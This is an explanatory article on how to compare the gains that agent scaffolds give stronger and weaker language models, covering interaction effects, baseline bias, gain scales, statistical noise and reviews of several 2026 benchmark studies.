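# Comparing scaffold gains across AI models: gain scales, benchmark floors and ceilings, and tuning effort

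## What does it mean to say that a scaffold helps one model more than another?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text to follow it. On its own, it can answer a question, but it cannot open a file, run a test or find out whether its answer worked. An agent can do these things. It pursues a goal by repeatedly observing something outside itself, acting, reading the result and adjusting. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, treat an agent built on a language model as two coupled parts, the model and the software around it. The software determines what text reaches the model, which actions the model can take, what the system stores between steps and how it checks the work. Engineers call this software a scaffold or a harness. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), who read the source code of eleven agents for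 *Harness Engineering*, treat the two words as near-synonyms.

Scaffolds vary widely in size. The smallest that Barbaste and colleagues examined, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model one tool, a command line. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has 43 tools and a permission system, and can start other agents to do parts of a job.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple scaffold that alternates reasoning and action. The scaffold sends the model a task with worked examples. The model writes a short thought and then an action, such as a search. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a step limit. In the question-answering experiments, the model could fetch the opening sentences of a Wikipedia entry, find a phrase on the page,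 or finish with an answer. To find out which of two magazines is older, it could look up one, note the founding year, look up the other and compare.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tests a more elaborate planner-actor-rater scaffold on general-assistant tasks. A planner splits the task into subtasks, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater reviews progress and either declares the job finished or asks for revisions. The same model plays all three roles under different instructions. Compared with ReAct, this scaffold has an extra chance to catch mistakes, but it can also fail in new ways, since the planner can split the task badly and the rater can approve bad work.

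Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, traced a case where the scaffold made a large difference. A very small model, with 0.75 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), tried to list a directory with a badly formed command. It got an error message and issued the command again, 274 times in all, until the text filled its context window, the most text it can take in at once. By then it had written nothing. Under Mingbird, Wang and Huang's own scaffold, the same model scored 0.786 out of 1 on the same task. Mingbird has a ready-made tool for listing directories, blocks repeated calls and clears out the context when the model gets stuck.

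Elicitation is the work people do to get a model to show what it can do, such as building a better scaffold, rewording prompts, tuning settings or allowing bigger budgets. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the score better elicitation would have obtained. *ReCreate* (2026) gives a rough idea of its size for one older model, GPT-4o, under five scaffolds on 300 software bugs. The best scaffold solved 147 bugs, while 184 were solved by at least one of the five. Some of the 37 extra bugs are probably due to luck, because five attempts with a single scaffold would also solve more bugs than one attempt.

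### Gains and interactions

A model's baseline score is its score with no scaffold, or with the simplest scaffold in the comparison. The scaffold gain is the change in that score when a given scaffold replaces the baseline setup. Saying that a scaffold helps one model more than another means comparing two gains, which takes at least four scores. The scores below are for two older Anthropic models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compiled them from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

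| | Plain scaffold (mini-SWE-agent) | Elaborate scaffold (OpenHands) | Scaffold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 52.80% | 66.40% | +13.60 points |
| Stronger model (Claude 4 Sonnet) | 64.93% | 70.40% | +5.47 points |
| Stronger minus weaker | 12.13 points | 4.00 points | −8.13 points |

The number in the bottom right corner is the interaction, which is the difference between the two models' scaffold gains. The rows show that the elaborate scaffold added 8.13 points less to the stronger model, and the columns show that it shrank the stronger model's lead by the same amount. An interaction of zero would mean that the scaffold added the same number of points to both models.

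A scaffold can also help one model and harm another. In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) gave six models 24 small file-editing and reporting tasks, with instructions of varying detail. Replacing a two-line prompt with a four-step procedure and a list of permitted files raised a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0% to 58.3%. The same change lowered Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 95.8% to 58.3%, because the model stopped giving its answers in the required format. Cho ran each combination only once, but these changes are far too big for a rerun to reverse. When the gains have opposite signs, it is also clear which one is larger.

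### Which model is the weak one?

Using baseline scores to decide which model is weaker biases the comparison of scaffold gains, because the baseline score is also used to calculate the gain. Suppose two models would each average 50% over many runs, but in one baseline run the first happens to score 45% and the second 55%. If both are run again with a scaffold that has no effect, each will score 50% on average. The model labeled weaker will therefore appear to gain five points on average, and the one labeled stronger will appear to lose five.

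Medical statisticians have known about this for decades. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (2013), by Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, describes trials of blood-pressure drugs that seemed to work best on the patients with the highest pressure, a pattern that disappeared under a more suitable analysis. In *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level…*, a paper on brain stimulation, Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022) generated random "before" and "after" scores for 50 imaginary, untreated people. The correlation between baseline and improvement was −0.67. When they split the sample in half by baseline score, the low scorers improved and the high scorers declined, and both changes were statistically significant.

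The bias grows with the share of the difference between baselines that is noise. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning over long texts, Qwen3.8-27B went from 0% without a scaffold to 38.5% with its best one, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 60% to 68%. A 60-point gap in baselines is too large to be luck. But the comparison uses whichever scaffold turned out best for each model, which inflates every gain, and models with similar low baselines can gain very different amounts. GLM-5.3 started at 9.5% and gained 33 points, while Gemini 3.8 Flash started at 10% and gained 15.

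It is cleaner to rank the models by something other than the baseline under study. Hu and colleagues used an outside index of coding ability. Cho sorted models by size and by how people run them, "to avoid circularity", but found that size was a poor guide. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 91.7% under all three sets of instructions, as steady as a model with sixty times as many parameters. In Wang and Huang's study, a 4.7-billion-parameter model outscored a 35.5-billion-parameter one on the same eighteen tasks. An independent test of performance therefore seems better than a parameter count. If no such test is available, a researcher can run the baseline twice, using one run to rank the models and the other to calculate the gains. Chiolero and colleagues note that noise in the ranking run then pulls the estimated relationship towards zero, which is a less serious error than finding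 a relationship that doesn't exist.

### The two opposing claims

One view is that scaffolds supply what weak models lack. A weak model loses track of its progress, repeats failed steps and formats answers badly, and ordinary code can prevent many of these mistakes. A strong model already avoids them, so a scaffold has less to add. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which strong models built scaffolds for weaker ones, argues along these lines that a small model may fail because of the load a task places on it as well as because it lacks ability.

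Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, define a scaffold as an outside procedure that calls a fixed model many times and keeps a record between calls. For example, a model that can only tell whether one point links to another can still find a route through a network if the scaffold keeps a list of the places already visited. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, they prove that a model of fixed depth with only a short chain of reasoning cannot do the whole search by itself on every network. In their experiments, training a model of the same size on records of the scaffold's work did not close the gap, but using a bigger model did. On that account, a scaffold gives a small model some of what a larger model already has.

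The opposite view is that weak models cannot use complex scaffolds because they misread long instructions, call tools wrongly, and make poor plans. When Yao and colleagues tried ReAct on the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of Google's PaLM model, it did worst of the four prompting methods they compared. After further training on 3,000 examples it did best, so the smaller models had lacked practice at working in the loop. A big scaffold also uses up context. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) notes, in discussing cost, that general-purpose scaffolds carry all their components into every task, and a small model has the least context to spare.

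Hu and colleagues conclude that, on routine bug repair, complex scaffolds mostly make up for weaker models. On open-ended jobs, such as writing a whole program from scratch, they call the same scaffolds "capability amplifiers", which only sufficiently capable models can exploit.

I suspect that how much a scaffold helps a given model depends a lot on whether code or the model itself does the scaffold's work. Qian and colleagues' scaffolds rely heavily on fixed code, written by a stronger model, and that code works equally well with any model. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), by contrast, a second copy of the same model reviews every step that the first one proposes, so a weak model gets a weak reviewer. Compared with a scaffold made of code, this arrangement raised the scores of the two strongest models tested by 1 and 4 points and lowered those of the two weakest by 1 and 12.

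### Five explanations for an apparent difference

When a study reports that a scaffold helped one model more than another, five explanations are possible, and more than one can apply.

1. The difference is real. One model does get more out of the scaffold, and would do so again on fresh tasks of the same kind, after equal effort on both models.
2. The difference comes from the gain scale. A model that goes from 10% to 20% has gained 10 points and doubled its score. One that goes from 50% to 65% has gained 15 points but improved by only 30%. Either can be the bigger gain.
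3. The benchmark has a floor or a ceiling: it is so hard for one of the models, or so easy, that real improvement hardly shows. At the top of Wang and Huang's size range, Mingbird and a rival scaffold both got full marks on eight of eighteen tasks, and those tasks could no longer tell the two apart.
4. One model received more tuning. Mingbird's makers wrote it for models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, whereas two of the four rival scaffolds are products whose makers had strong models in mind. Part of Mingbird's lead on small models may simply reflect that.
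5. The difference is chance. When Wang and Huang ran identical setups again, average scores moved by as much as 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An interaction is more affected by chance than an ordinary score because it combines the random error of four scores. If each score has the same standard error (the typical size of its random error) and the errors are independent, the interaction's standard error is twice as large. With the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of the interaction in the table above is roughly 4 points, or somewhat less because all four scores use the same tasks. An interaction of 8 points is then about two standard errors from zero. That is suggestive, but leaderboard scores can't show whether the scaffold itself helps one model more, because nobody held tuning effort equal across the entries. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also found suggestive but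 inconclusive evidence, in a larger sample of seven models. The advantage of one scaffold over two others varied across the models more than chance would predict, with p-values of 0.013 and 0.019, but these were not corrected for the number of comparisons.

### Who relies on the answer

Anyone forecasting what open-weight models will do has to judge whether scaffolds help weaker or stronger models more. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters for download and cannot take them back, so other people can keep building scaffolds for it long after its release. Tests at release cover only the scaffolds that exist then. If weaker models gain more, later scaffolds will bring today's open models closer to the leading ones than their release scores suggest, but if stronger models gain more, later scaffolds will widen the gap. *SemaClaw* (2026) frames the question as whether scaffold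 work substitutes for model capability or complements it, and points out that reliable substitution would change how small, cheap models compete with the largest ones.

The problem also affects people who compare models without making forecasts. Starace points out that when one team tests model A with its best scaffold and another tests model B with theirs, the difference in scores reflects both the models and the scaffolds, and any forecast built on those scores has the same problem. If there were no interaction, researchers could measure what the scaffold adds to one model and subtract the same amount from the other's score. With an interaction, the right amount to subtract differs between models, and the only way to find it is to run both models under both scaffolds.

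## What have controlled comparisons found?

The cleanest way to measure the interaction between model and scaffold is a crossed design, in which every model runs under every scaffold on the same tasks. Two studies from 2026 came close to this design and reached opposite conclusions. Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, but found that the most capable Anthropic model in the study was the most sensitive on the harder questions. Qian and colleagues had other models write scaffolds for two target models, and the weaker target gained more than twice as much as the stronger one.

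### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2. The scaffolds were ReAct, planner-actor-rater, and a planner-then-executor design, in which the model writes a plan without tools, then starts afresh with the plan and carries it out. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 (in rising order of capability), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model was to try each question three times under each scaffold, for a total of 6,255 attempts.

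Starace registered the predictions publicly before collecting any data. One was that the three frontier models, Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5, would have smaller scaffold gaps than Haiku and Sonnet. A model's scaffold gap is its best score minus its worst across the three scaffolds.

The table gives two versions of each of these gaps, in percentage points. One counts 314 failed attempts by the Claude models as wrong answers, and the other leaves them out. Those attempts failed because Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the company's own code library could not read.

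| Model | Level 1, failures wrong | Level 1, failures left out | Level 2, failures wrong | Level 2, failures left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

With the failures left out, the gaps shrink from Haiku to Opus at Level 1, as predicted, but not at Level 2. There, Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, a 28-point gap and the largest in the study. Starace concluded that the predicted direction was wrong.

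Starace fitted two regressions to test whether scaffold effects differ between models. The first predicts the log-odds of a correct answer from the scaffold, the model and the level, with an allowance for how hard each question is. The second also lets each scaffold's effect vary by model, which adds eight parameters (two scaffolds besides ReAct, times four models besides Opus). If scaffolds affected every model equally, the chi-square statistic for the improvement in fit would exceed 15.5 one time in twenty. It was 82.95 with failures counted as wrong, 122.18 with failures left out, and 81.38 on the questions where every combination of model and scaffold had at least one clean attempt.

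These numbers are probably too high, because the regression treats a model's three attempts at the same question as independent after adjusting for the question's difficulty. But even a third of 81.38 would be well beyond what chance would produce, so the models did respond differently.

It's much less clear that the stronger models gained more. The gap statistic counts harm the same as help, and Haiku's 23-point gap at Level 1 is all harm, because planner-then-executor cut its score from 46% to 23% while planner-actor-rater left it unchanged. The next table shows the gains over ReAct at Level 2. Where there are two numbers, the first counts failed attempts as wrong and the second excludes them.

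| Model | ReAct score | Gain, planner-actor-rater | Gain, planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | +11.2 / +19.3 | −8.9 / −6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | +9.7 / +22.1 | +7.4 / +18.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | +14.0 / +27.9 | +9.7 / +26.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | +5.8 | +16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | +1.6 | +5.8 |

With planner-actor-rater, the three Claude models gained the most, and the two models with the highest ReAct scores gained the least. With planner-then-executor, the weakest model got worse and the other four improved. In Starace's interpretation, the multi-agent advantage depends on model family rather than capability. In the earlier table, the three frontier models have a smaller average gap than Haiku and Sonnet in all four columns, so the registered prediction fits the data better than its formal rejection suggests. Opus at Level 2 is the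 main exception.

One of three faults that affect the study's results is that the ReAct condition had different tools. It kept the standard setup, with a web browser that the model steers from page to page, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Any gain over ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor shared tools, so comparing them gives the study's cleanest evidence of an interaction between model and scaffold. At Level 2, with failures counted as wrong, Haiku scored 20 points higher with planner-actor-rater than with planner-then-executor, and Gemini scored 11 points lower.

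The server errors are another problem because they affected only the two structured scaffolds. Opus lost 43 of its 258 Level 2 attempts to them with planner-actor-rater, 53 with planner-then-executor and none with ReAct. Counting these attempts as wrong answers understates the scaffolds' gains. Leaving them out probably overstates the gains, because the errors occurred after the software had trimmed earlier web pages from the model's context, and attempts long enough to need trimming were probably on harder questions. Opus's true gap at Level 2 is probably between 14 and 28 points.

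The registered plan was to run the models with reasoning on, and Starace switched it off to control costs. This is fair to all five models, but it limits how well the result applies to the way people use them. A strong model normally plans before it acts. With reasoning off, the scaffold's planning step may have replaced planning that Opus would otherwise have done unaided. If so, Opus would gain less from the scaffold with reasoning on.

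### Scaffolds written by other models

Qian and colleagues tested scaffolds on four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. BigToM has two-choice questions about a character who did or did not see something change. Hi-ToM has questions about nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another person thinks. MMToM-QA covers the goals and beliefs behind household actions, and MuMA-ToM does the same for several people interacting.

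In each run, a "builder" model worked inside a coding product with the task instructions, a way of calling the target model and 195 labelled example questions. It wrote a scaffold, tested it on the examples, studied the mistakes and revised it, usually about five times. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions. Of the 72 runs, 57 had GPT-5.4-mini as the target and 15 had Gemini-3.5-flash. Five builders wrote scaffolds for both targets, with three runs per target, and these matched runs are the ones to compare.

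GPT-5.4-mini went from 0.488 to 0.750 on average (the results for the five builders actually average 0.757). Gemini-3.5-flash went from 0.761 to 0.871. GPT-5.4-mini gained more with every builder. When GPT-5.5 wrote the scaffolds, the gains were 37 and 14 points, and when Grok-0.1, the least successful builder, wrote them, they were 7.5 and 2. The results by benchmark look rather different:

| Benchmark | Baseline, GPT-5.4-mini | Baseline, Gemini-3.5-flash | With scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini | With scaffold, Gemini-3.5-flash | Gain, GPT-5.4-mini | Gain, Gemini-3.5-flash |
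|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.92 | +0.39 | +0.42 |
| Hi-ToM | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.77 | +0.16 | −0.04 |
| MMToM-QA | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.84 | +0.28 | +0.09 |
| MuMA-ToM | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.96 | +0.24 | −0.02 |

On BigToM, both models started near 0.50, the score expected from guessing, and gained about equally. The weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, gained more overall entirely because of the other three benchmarks, where Gemini started 25 to 51 points ahead and, at least on MuMA-ToM, had almost no room to improve. With scaffolds, Gemini scored below its baseline in 9 of the 20 pairings of builder and benchmark, while GPT-5.4-mini never did.

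The two models' average gains differ by about 15 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance with this many questions. Repeat builds of the same setup had an average standard deviation of 3.6 points.

The difference is harder to interpret because code answered many of the questions instead of the target model. In the scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini that recorded this, fixed rules answered about 94% of the BigToM questions, 51% of Hi-ToM, 44% of MMToM-QA and 36% of MuMA-ToM. If rules answered every question, both models would finish with the same score, and the weaker one would gain more by exactly the amount it had been behind. Something close to this happened with UserHarness, a human-designed scaffold for theory-of-mind questions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.939 with it and Gemini 0.941, which reduced a 27-point gap to 0.2 points.

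The design also isn't fully crossed. Each target got its own scaffolds, and the builders tended to use fewer fixed rules for Gemini. The study therefore compares how much a builder can do for each target, which is a reasonable question but a different one from what the same scaffold does for both models. With only two targets, from different companies, any difference between GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash could come from model strength or from something else.

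The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because the model itself did the scaffold's planning on GAIA, while code written by the scaffold's builder handled much of the task in the theory-of-mind study. That difference would explain why Haiku scored lower with the planner-then-executor scaffold while GPT-5.4-mini never fell below its baseline, but no experiment has tested both kinds of scaffold on the same tasks and models.

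### How noisy is an interaction?

Suppose a model solves each of *n* independent tasks with probability *p*. The variance of its score is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, or about 0.25/*n* when *p* is near 50%, so the standard error is about 0.5/√*n*. The standard error of an interaction, the difference between two models' scaffold gains, is twice that, or about 1/√*n*. With GAIA's 86 Level 2 questions, that is about 11 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval would extend about 21 points either side of the estimate.

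The same formula gives the number of tasks a study needs. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. This requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 to reach the 5% significance threshold plus 0.84 so that 80% of results exceed it. For a 10-point interaction, the standard error can be at most 0.10/2.8, so *n* must be at least (2.8/0.10)², or about 780 tasks per cell. A 5-point interaction needs four times as many. A 10-point gain for one model needs about 390 per cell, because it involves two scores instead of four.

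Very few agent benchmarks have 780 tasks, but the formula is pessimistic because it assumes that each cell uses different tasks. In a crossed design, all the cells use the same tasks, and a task that is hard under one scaffold is usually hard under the other, so much of the random variation from the choice of tasks cancels out. If a model's results under the two scaffolds have a correlation of *r* across tasks, and results from different models are equally correlated whichever scaffolds they use, the standard error falls to √((1 − *r*)/*n*).

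Two studies published enough detail to estimate *r*. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues gave Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. It solved 18 with a scaffold called openJiuwen and 11 with DeepSeek Harness, a difference of 11 percentage points. The two scaffolds got the same result on 54 tasks, only openJiuwen succeeded on 8, and only DeepSeek Harness succeeded on 1. The standard error of the difference would be 7.4 points if the scores came from separate sets of tasks, but it is 4.6 points using the paired results, which implies a correlation (*r*) of about 0.6.

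The other estimate comes from *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind ReAct), which ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 274 tasks with each of two scaffolds. The model got full marks with both scaffolds on 49 tasks, with only one on 56 and with neither on 169, so the correlation between the two scaffolds' results was about 0.5. With correlations like these, a study could detect a 10-point interaction with 300 to 400 tasks, which is still more than most of the studies here used.

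Repeating attempts also helps, but only up to a point. A model can fail a task because it was unlucky that time, or because the task doesn't suit it. Averaging three attempts cuts the variance from luck to a third but leaves the variance between tasks unchanged, so three attempts at 86 questions give a less precise estimate than single attempts at 258 different ones. Starace accounted for this by resampling the questions with replacement 5,000 times, keeping all the attempts at a question together, and measuring how much the results varied. The intervals from this method imply a standard error of 4 to 5 points for most of the Level 2 gains. If the gains of two models are roughly independent, their difference has a standard error of about 6 points, a little over half of what the simple formula gives.

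On GAIA with planner-actor-rater, Opus gained 3 points more than Haiku if failed attempts count as wrong and 9 points more if they don't. Neither difference is clearly different from zero. With planner-then-executor, the difference was 19 or 34 points, depending on how failed attempts are counted, and at least three standard errors from zero either way. So the evidence that Opus, the strongest Claude model, gained more than Haiku, the weakest, comes almost entirely from planner-then-executor, which lowered Haiku's score.

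The gap statistic is the best scaffold's score minus the worst's, so it can't be negative, and its confidence interval will nearly always exclude zero even if the scaffolds are equally good. Starace treats GPT-5.5's 5.8-point gap at Level 2 as borderline evidence of a scaffold effect because its interval narrowly excludes zero. But a direct comparison of the same two scaffolds gives an interval of −1.6 to +13.2 points, which includes zero.

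### Larger crossed designs

Yao and colleagues ran ten models under seven scaffolds, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. The 274 tasks were mostly office and software jobs, such as cleaning sales data or updating a set of records, with credit for each part completed. Each combination ran once per task.

Models with higher average scores varied less across scaffolds. The standard deviation across the seven scaffolds was 1.9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, and 14.6 points for Qwen3.8-27B, the worst. The rank correlation between a model's average score and this spread was −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. Part of this correlation is circular, because a scaffold that works very badly with a model both lowers its average and widens its spread. The relationship also disappeared under a stricter measure, the share of tasks completed in full, where the correlation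 was +0.16.

All seven scaffolds are finished products, so none is a plain baseline for measuring gains. The closest is Nanobot, which its makers call ultra-lightweight. Moving from Nanobot to OpenCode added 31 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 7 for Gemma-4-31B, the two small models that the researchers ran themselves. It added 2 to 9 points for the other eight models, about 4 on average. The standard error of a difference between two models' gains is probably 2 to 3 points here, so Qwen clearly gained more than the others, but Gemma may not have.

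Qwen's trouble was partly a compatibility problem. It scored 26 with the Goose scaffold and 65 with OpenCode. Yao and colleagues inspected 261 of its Goose attempts and found that it called nonexistent tools on 33 tasks, nearly always to read a file. In Goose, models are meant to read text files through the command line, and the other models did so. But those 33 tasks can account for at most a third of the 39-point gap. In other attempts, Qwen recovered from a bad call and reached the right decisions but never wrote the files the task asked for.

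The researchers also tested whether matching scaffolds to models is worth the effort. They picked the best scaffold for each model using some of the tasks, then scored those choices on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points and changed average scores by no more than 0.14 points in either direction. I think this is among the most useful results in the literature, because the test avoids the inflated benefit that comes from choosing and scoring scaffolds on the same tasks.

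Li and colleagues found much bigger interactions on harder tasks. They ran five models under four scaffolds on three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 8 points with OpenHands but lost to it by 30 points with PI, a lean scaffold. Some of this 38-point swing is probably luck, because it is the largest of the 60 possible interactions on that benchmark. But it is three to four standard errors from zero, and the researchers identified a plausible cause. PI's command line has no default time limit, and 34 attempts on two of the benchmarks got stuck waiting for a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on most commands.

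Claude and GPT are both strong models, so the swing has little to do with weakness. To compare models of different strengths, we can treat PI as the plain scaffold and openJiuwen as the elaborate one. GPT-6 Astra had the highest PI score on all three benchmarks and gained the least each time from switching to openJiuwen (+1.0, −1.8 and −6.3 points). That fits the view that scaffolds mostly help weaker models, although choosing the strongest model by its baseline score introduces some regression to the mean. The other four models don't follow this pattern. On Terminal-Bench 4, Kimi K3 gained 17 points, while the weaker DeepSeek V4 Pro gained under 2. DeepSeek solved only 2 to 6 of the 63 tasks with any of the four scaffolds, so there was little chance of seeing a difference.

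Kimi's results with OpenHands show how a scaffold can fail a particular model. Kimi often tried to edit a file without including the new text. OpenHands stops an attempt after several identical failures in a row, and it did so 55 times in the study, 48 of them because of this mistake. Only one of the 55 attempts scored above zero. On one task, Kimi finished designing a solution, but it made the same bad call four times and OpenHands stopped it before it had written any code. The same design passed with PI and with openJiuwen.

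Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode on ten Qwen and DeepSeek models and concluded that the answer depends on the kind of task. On 300 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6.0 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. This 3.3-point difference has a standard error of perhaps 4 to 6 points, so it is weak evidence by itself. The smooth narrowing across the five Qwen models is better evidence. The DeepSeek models had no such trend. The oldest gained little from OpenCode, the middle ones gained more, and the newest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent.

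On ProgramBench, a program-writing benchmark, Hu and colleagues found that only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. It added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the full set of 200 tasks, compared with 2.7 and 0.6 points on SWE-bench Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest that years of attention to bug-fixing benchmarks may have trained models to fix bugs with little help. They saw a similar pattern on GitTaskBench, which tests the use of existing code repositories, and identified the model in each family at which OpenCode began to help. Because that comparison used only 54 tasks, repeating it could easily identify different models.

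The largest collection of results can't settle the matter. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) compiled scores for 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks to test whether a small selection of tasks could replace a full benchmark. When Ndzomga chose the tasks using some scaffolds and then tested agents built on another, the selection still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, but it predicted their scores much less well.

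Each agent in the ranking is a model together with its scaffold, and a few tasks rank those combinations much as the full benchmark does. This doesn't show that the best model is the same under every scaffold, since Claude could still beat GPT under one and lose under another. It is also hard to use the data to compare scaffold gains for weak and strong models. Seven of the eight benchmarks have only two scaffolds. The eighth, Terminal-Bench 2.0, has 101 agents built on 23 scaffolds, with five attempts per task, but these are leaderboard entries, and the people who submitted them chose which model to pair with which scaffold.

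## Why can the same scores show a larger gain for either model?

Researchers usually measure a scaffold gain by subtracting the old score from the new one, in percentage points. By that measure, the weaker of the two models that Qian and colleagues tested gained more than twice as much as the stronger one. Researchers can also divide the new score by the old one, or calculate the share of failures that went away. All three methods describe the same four scores correctly, but which model gained more can depend on the method.

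### Four gain scales

Let *b* be a model's baseline score and *s* its score with the scaffold, both written as fractions between 0 and 1. The four common scales are:

- Point gain: *s* − *b*
- Relative gain: *s* / *b*
- Share of failures removed, also called normalised gain: (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)
- Log-odds gain: ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) − ln(*b*/(1 − *b*))

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves 75% of its tasks has odds of 3. A log-odds gain of 0.69 means the odds doubled. Many statisticians report the factor by which the odds changed, called the odds ratio, which is *e* raised to the power of the log-odds gain.

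Suppose a scaffold takes a weak model from 5% to 15% and a strong one from 50% to 70%.

| Scale | Weak model | Strong model | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point gain | 15 − 5 = 10 points | 70 − 50 = 20 points | Strong |
| Relative gain | 15 / 5 = 3.0 | 70 / 50 = 1.4 | Weak |
| Share of failures removed | 10 / 95 = 11% | 20 / 50 = 40% | Strong |
| Log-odds gain | −1.73 − (−2.94) = 1.21 | 0.85 − 0 = 0.85 | Weak |

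This scaffold tripled the weak model's success rate and raised the strong model's by less than half, which could be used to argue that scaffolds mostly help weak models. But it also removed 40% of the strong model's failures and only 11% of the weak model's, which could be used to argue that scaffolds mostly help strong models.

The scales disagree because they weight points differently across the range from 0 to 100%. Point gain counts every point equally. Relative gain depends on the difference between the logarithms of the scores, so a point counts more at low scores. Going from 5% to 15% counts the same as going from 30% to 90%. The share of failures removed depends on the difference between the logarithms of the failure rates, so a point counts more at high scores. Going from 50% to 70% counts the same as going from 95% to 97%. Log-odds gives more weight to points near both ends, so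 one point near 5% counts about five times as much as one near 50%.

The log-odds gain combines two of the other measures: it equals ln(relative gain) − ln(1 − share of failures removed). That is 1.10 + 0.11 for the weak model and 0.34 + 0.51 for the strong model. Log-odds gain therefore behaves much like relative gain on a very hard benchmark, and like the share of failures removed on a very easy one.

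### Two published comparisons on all four scales

The next table applies the formulas to the theory-of-mind averages from Qian and colleagues and to Starace's GAIA Level 2 results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which measure the effect of replacing ReAct with the planner-actor-rater scaffold. Each cell gives the weaker model's gain, then the stronger model's.

| Comparison | Points | Relative | Failures removed | Log-odds |
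|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini / Gemini-3.5-flash | 26 / 11 | 1.54 / 1.14 | 51% / 46% | 1.15 / 0.75 |
| Haiku / Opus, server failures counted as wrong | 11 / 14 | 1.36 / 1.25 | 16% / 32% | 0.49 / 0.60 |
| Haiku / Opus, server failures left out | 19 / 28 | 1.61 / 1.50 | 28% / 63% | 0.81 / 1.40 |

In the theory-of-mind study, the weaker model gained more on every scale, but how much more depends heavily on the scale. The two models gained about equally in the share of failures removed, where they differ by 5 percentage points with a standard error of about 4. That standard error assumes that scaffolds built for Gemini vary as much between repeat builds as those built for GPT-5.4-mini.

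Similarly, Qian and colleagues found that point gains correlated at 0.75 with headroom, the distance between the baseline and 100%, across their pairings of model, builder and benchmark. They concluded that scaffolds help wherever a model still has correctable failures, and that the target's headroom matters more than its identity. Some of the correlation is arithmetic, since a low baseline makes both the gain and the headroom larger. Point gains would be exactly proportional to headroom if scaffolds removed the same share of failures everywhere, but the share varied by benchmark. The scaffolds removed about 84% of Gemini's failures on BigToM and 36% on MMToM-QA, and added failures on the other two benchmarks.

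Gemini's drop from 0.98 to 0.96 on MuMA-ToM doubled its failures, so the share of failures removed is −100%. Averaging Gemini's shares over the four benchmarks gives roughly zero, whereas averaging the scores first gives the 46% in the table. For GPT-5.4-mini, both methods give about 50%. Only point gains are always the same under both methods. Averaging the scores first seems more sensible here, because averaging the shares lets a handful of questions on one nearly solved benchmark cancel out hundreds of corrected answers on another. Log-odds has the same weakness. Gemini's two-point loss on MuMA-ToM is 0.71 in log-odds, as large as GPT-5.4-mini's rise from 0.57 to 0.73 on Hi-ToM.

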